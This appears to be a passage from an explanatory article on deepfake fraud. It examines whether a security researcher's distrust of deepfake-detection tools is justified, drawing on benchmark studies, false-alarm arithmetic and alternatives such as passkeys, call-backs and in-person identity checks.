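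A director who goes from fifty online videos to five has therefore gained very little. Someone with no public recordings is harder to clone, although a criminal could still ring them and record the conversation. Teachers and salespeople have to speak to do their jobs, and Harry's videos were meant to bring in customers. Deleting old recordings doesn't remove copies that other people have saved. For most people with a public role, trying to keep their voice away from criminals is probably not worth the effort.

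Keeping quiet about their movements is more worthwhile, because a true detail like Harry's lunch makes a false message more convincing. In his account, Moore doesn't say how he knew about the lunch, so the test doesn't show that posting less would have stopped him. But a stranger would have had to find out about it, and a photo posted from the restaurant would have made that easy.

Information about a director's whereabouts also goes out of date, whereas a voice recording from 2019 may still be good enough to clone. Directors can keep their promotional videos online and wait until they are home to post about a trip. Colleagues and event organisers can give away the same details, so it helps to ask them to wait too.

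## Why does Moore distrust deepfake-detection tools, and is he right?

A *detection tool* is software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a recording or live call. People might use one because most of us are bad at spotting fakes. Moore advises against relying on these tools because, as he told HCAMag, he eventually fooled every one he tested. He also told Smashing Security that a tool that catches a fake now may pass one as genuine a few months later.

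According to Biometric Update, Moore said at RSAC that detectors were getting better at finding visual flaws and the patterns of cloned voices, but were still imperfect and prone to *false positives*, or marking genuine recordings and calls as fake.

Moore's own evidence is thin, because in these accounts he doesn't name the tools or say how many attempts each one took. His word "eventually" suggests that some of them caught him at first, and a criminal may get only one chance at a real bank. Independent tests are better evidence, and they support him more strongly on video than on audio.

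### How a detector works

Developers train detection software on many recordings labelled real or fake, and it learns which traces tend to appear in the fakes. In a video, these might be odd skin texture, a badly blended edge around the face, or small jumps between frames. The tool then scores each new recording and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

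Detection software learns the traces left by the generators its developers used, so it may miss fakes from a new generator that leaves different ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites research on detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard laboratory collection of recordings but had error rates above 50% on others.

Fakes are even harder to detect on calls. A traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies and compresses the sound, which can remove the traces detectors rely on or add distortions. Most detectors are also designed for complete recordings, but a tool on a live call has to analyze speech as it arrives.

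Some detectors are less accurate on faces that weren't in their training data. One called ICT was trained on celebrity faces and did well on fakes of celebrities. On fakes of unfamiliar actors, it scored only 61%, where guessing would score 50%, according to *SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The face of a finance director at a small firm is unlikely to be in any detector's training data.

### How detectors do on real fakes

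Le and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, tested 16 leading video detectors. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector gets 100%.

CSIRO (2025) tested 16 detectors and concluded that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. The two best averaged about 98% on fakes the researchers had made themselves, but no detector got above 70% on 1,896 clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. Some missed every fake in those clips, even at their supposedly best threshold.

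Two other studies found similar drops:

| Study | Detectors | AUC on older or laboratory material | AUC on newer or real-world material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 16 for video | About 98% for the best two | No higher than 70% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Open-source, for video, audio and images | Close to 100% | No higher than 58% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Nine for video | 76% to 94% | 44% to 70% |

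The second study in the table, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material is realistic but unusually difficult, because users often submitted things they couldn't judge themselves.

Shykula and colleagues' detectors were trained on manipulated faces rather than fully generated clips, so they might perform better on a new face swap than the result suggests.

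These figures are all for detectors that researchers can download, but a bank would probably buy a commercial one. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models and found that the best beat the free ones but fell short of trained analysts. None reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The audio tools' scores may even be too high, because when the analysts couldn't trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

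Commercial audio detectors now do much better, at least on clean recordings. The speech-testing company Podonos runs a public ranking based on 4,524 short English clips, half of them genuine, and doesn't publish which are which. In May 2026, two of the eight systems it listed were at least 95% accurate. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reported that 13 of 28 systems had reached that level by 29 October, and that the leader had made only three mistakes. Nine of the 11 downloadable systems still scored between 48% and 63%, and one of those nine called every clip fake.

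Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. Like most vendors in the ranking, Neural Defend ran its own software and sent Podonos the answers. The three commercial systems that Podonos ran itself came 9th, 17th and 18th. The genuine clips come from three public speech collections, which developers may have used for training, so real callers could be harder to judge. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, but had published no results for them by the October release. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* also warns that the test set will have to keep up with new generators.

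Moore is therefore right about video detectors, and right that detectors go out of date unless someone updates them. His distrust looks too sweeping for the best commercial audio tools, whose makers seem to be keeping up for now. But buyers can't assume that an expensive or well-known tool is among the best. The detector from Reality Defender, an established vendor, wrongly flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine speech it accepted for analysis.

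### Why most alarms may be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all calls are genuine. Take an invented example in which a company receives 10,000 calls and 10 are fake. Its detector catches nine of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls:

- 9 alarms are real;
- about 500 alarms are false (5% of 9,990);
- 9 out of 509 is about 1.8%, so fewer than two alarms in 100 are real.

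Staff who investigate hundreds of genuine callers will soon start ignoring the alarms. Customers won't enjoy it much either.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead when a test has unequal numbers of real and fake items, a problem that *VendorBench-100* (2026) raises. This detector is right about 95% of the time, but a useless one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, because it would miss only the 10 fakes.

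How far a company can trust an alarm depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine calls, the rate Neural Defend achieved on Podonos' clips, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. At Pindrop's rate of 6.2%, it would raise about 620 false alarms. A company should therefore ask a vendor for both the false-positive and false-negative rates and, as Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* recommends, try the tool on a sample of its own traffic before buying.

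### What detectors are good for

Detectors are most useful for deciding which calls to check more closely. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. Checking all 10,000 calls in the example would take 833 hours, while checking only the 509 flagged ones would take about 42 and still find nine of the 10 fakes. A large bank could manage 42 hours of checks, but no finance team would do 833. The software is also fast enough, since many of the systems in Podonos' ranking process a clip in well under a second.

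Software also does better than people in some tests. In Müller and Choong's listening game, a detector was right 94.5% of the time, more than 20 percentage points better than the players. Its accuracy stayed above 84% on every family of voice generator tested.

Banks and the companies that check their customers' identities have the most to gain from detection tools, because they see so many faces and voices. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) advises identity-checking companies to invest in tools that look for synthetic media and for fake video fed into a check. Some products now target smaller users. OmniSpeech sells a live voice-clone detector through Zoom's app marketplace, according to the University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026). Avast has a feature for Windows PCs that looks for malicious audio in videos, according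 to Help Net Security's *Avast brings deepfake scam detection to Windows PCs and mobile devices*.

Moore's employer, ESET, is also keener on detectors than he is. Its consumer guide, which has no byline and quotes only one expert, the company's director of AI, Juraj Jánošík, recommends them to anyone in doubt about a video and tells organisations to build them into their content reviews. It says advanced tools can spot known techniques with up to 98% accuracy "when tested against existing datasets", but warns that newer methods can still get past them. That warning matters more than the 98% figure, because most of the detectors that Le and colleagues tested had also scored above 94% on a standard dataset before failing on clips from social media.

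The biggest danger is that people will treat a clean result as proof of authenticity. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct. An employee who already half believes the boss is on the line could easily do the same.

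Suppose the employee thinks there's an even chance that a call is fake, and uses the detector from the invented example. If it raises an alarm, the chance that the call is fake rises to about 95%. If it doesn't, the chance is still nearly one in 10, which is far too high for a large payment. An alarm is a good reason to stop the payment, but the employee should call back whether or not there is one.

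### What Moore would use instead

Moore prefers to verify who somebody is rather than judge whether their face or voice seems real. He is wary of relying on any single method, because he expects criminals to concentrate on whichever one becomes popular. Unlike detectors, his alternatives have no published error rates.

In his interview with Smashing Security, Moore suggested that people on a video call could confirm each other's identity through their phones. For logging in to accounts, he recommends passkeys. The user's device holds a secret key and uses it to answer a new mathematical challenge from the bank or employer at each login, so a criminal can't answer it with just a perfect copy of the user's face.

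Most modern phones and computers can store passkeys at no extra cost, so the main expense is for the company, which has to adapt its systems and help people who lose their devices. That help can become the weak point, because a passkey adds little protection if a support desk restores access to anyone who looks right on a video call.

A passkey also shows only that somebody has the same device as before. It would protect an existing bank customer from an impersonator, but it wouldn't have stopped Moore from opening an account under an invented name, because he could have registered his own phone.

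A more practical problem with identity checks on calls is that both people need a compatible service. In May 2026, Moore said that a company co-founded by Sam Altman had signed a deal with Zoom to help verify people, but that he had seen nothing for Microsoft Teams. Another company, Polyguard, offers encrypted calls between people whose identities it has checked, according to Biometric Update's *Scale of genai threat drives quest to develop the best deepfake detection tools*. Polyguard's chief executive calls most detectors largely ineffective, but he sells an alternative to them. Such services could work well between colleagues, but they won't help a parent who gets a call from a stranger's phone.

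Moore recommends combining several signals. For example, a bank might accept a customer's face on a familiar phone in their home town, but ask for more proof if the same face appeared on a new phone in another country. A detector's score could be one more signal, which is a better use for it than making the final decision.

This suits banks, which already hold much of the data. A small company would have to buy the service, and its customers or staff would have to accept more monitoring. Genuine users also buy new phones and go on holiday, so the system will produce false alarms too. New customers have no history to compare against. The signals also need to be independent, because a criminal who controls someone's phone may control the location it reports and the passkey stored on it.

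Face-swapping software can't change what an interviewer sees in person, and a company can keep the cost down by meeting only its finalists. Moore says that paying a third party to meet overseas candidates and check their documents adds only a small cost, but he gives no price.

Whether a visit is worth paying for depends on what a fake employee could do. Jack was offered a salary of £38,000, so a month's pay is about £3,200. If a visit cost £200 (an invented figure), the saved wages would cover it only if about one remote hire in 16 was fake, which seems far more than most companies would see. But someone with a company laptop could steal data or money worth much more than a month's pay, so the check makes most sense for jobs with access to sensitive systems.

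The employer should choose the third party itself and make sure the person at the meeting is the one it interviewed. A good counterfeit passport might still fool the person checking it, and a genuine candidate could pass the check and then let someone else do the job. Meetings are also too slow for urgent payment requests, for which a call to a known number is more practical.
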